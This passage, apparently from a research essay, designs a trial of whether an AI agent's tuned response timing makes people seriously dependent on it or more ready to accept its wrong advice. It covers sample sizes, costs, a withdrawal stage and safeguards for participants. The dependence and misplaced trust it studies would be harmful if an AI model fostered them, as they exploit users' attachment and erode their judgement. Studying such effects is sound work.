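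Average scores would not be enough, because serious harm may affect only a few people. Suppose 2% of people become seriously dependent on an agent with fixed timing and 4% on one with tuned timing (both figures are invented). By the same formula, detecting this doubling would take about 1,140 people in each group. At ten minutes a day for four weeks, GPT-Live-1 would cost about $16,000 per group, excluding payments to participants. A trial with 100 people in each group could easily find no difference even if tuned timing doubled the risk. If the larger trial found no difference, that would be evidence against a doubling of this size over four weeks, but not against smaller increases or harm from years of use.

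At the end of the trial, the researchers could withdraw the tuned timing from half the people who had it. If the timing had become part of their bond with the agent, these people should miss the agent as it was, and perhaps turn to it less when they are upset. To check whether any change in timing causes distress, the researchers could switch half of the fixed group to tuned timing at the same moment. Distress in both groups that switched would suggest that the change itself was the cause, while the loss would be the likelier cause if only those who lost the tuned timing were distressed. Those people might still just be frustrated that the agent had become less convenient, so the researchers should ask specifically about grief and comfort.

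This stage adds little to the cost, but it splits each group in half, so it can detect only larger effects. It also risks causing the distress it measures. Researchers should tell participants at the start that the agent's manner may change, and should restore the old timing at once for anyone badly upset. If nobody minded the change, timing might have played no part in their attachment, which could rest on the agent's personality or its memory of them. Or the timing might have helped them form a bond that no longer needed it. The advice test could help here too, because if people still accepted as much wrong advice under the new timing, the change would not be enough to undo the trust that the tuned timing had built.
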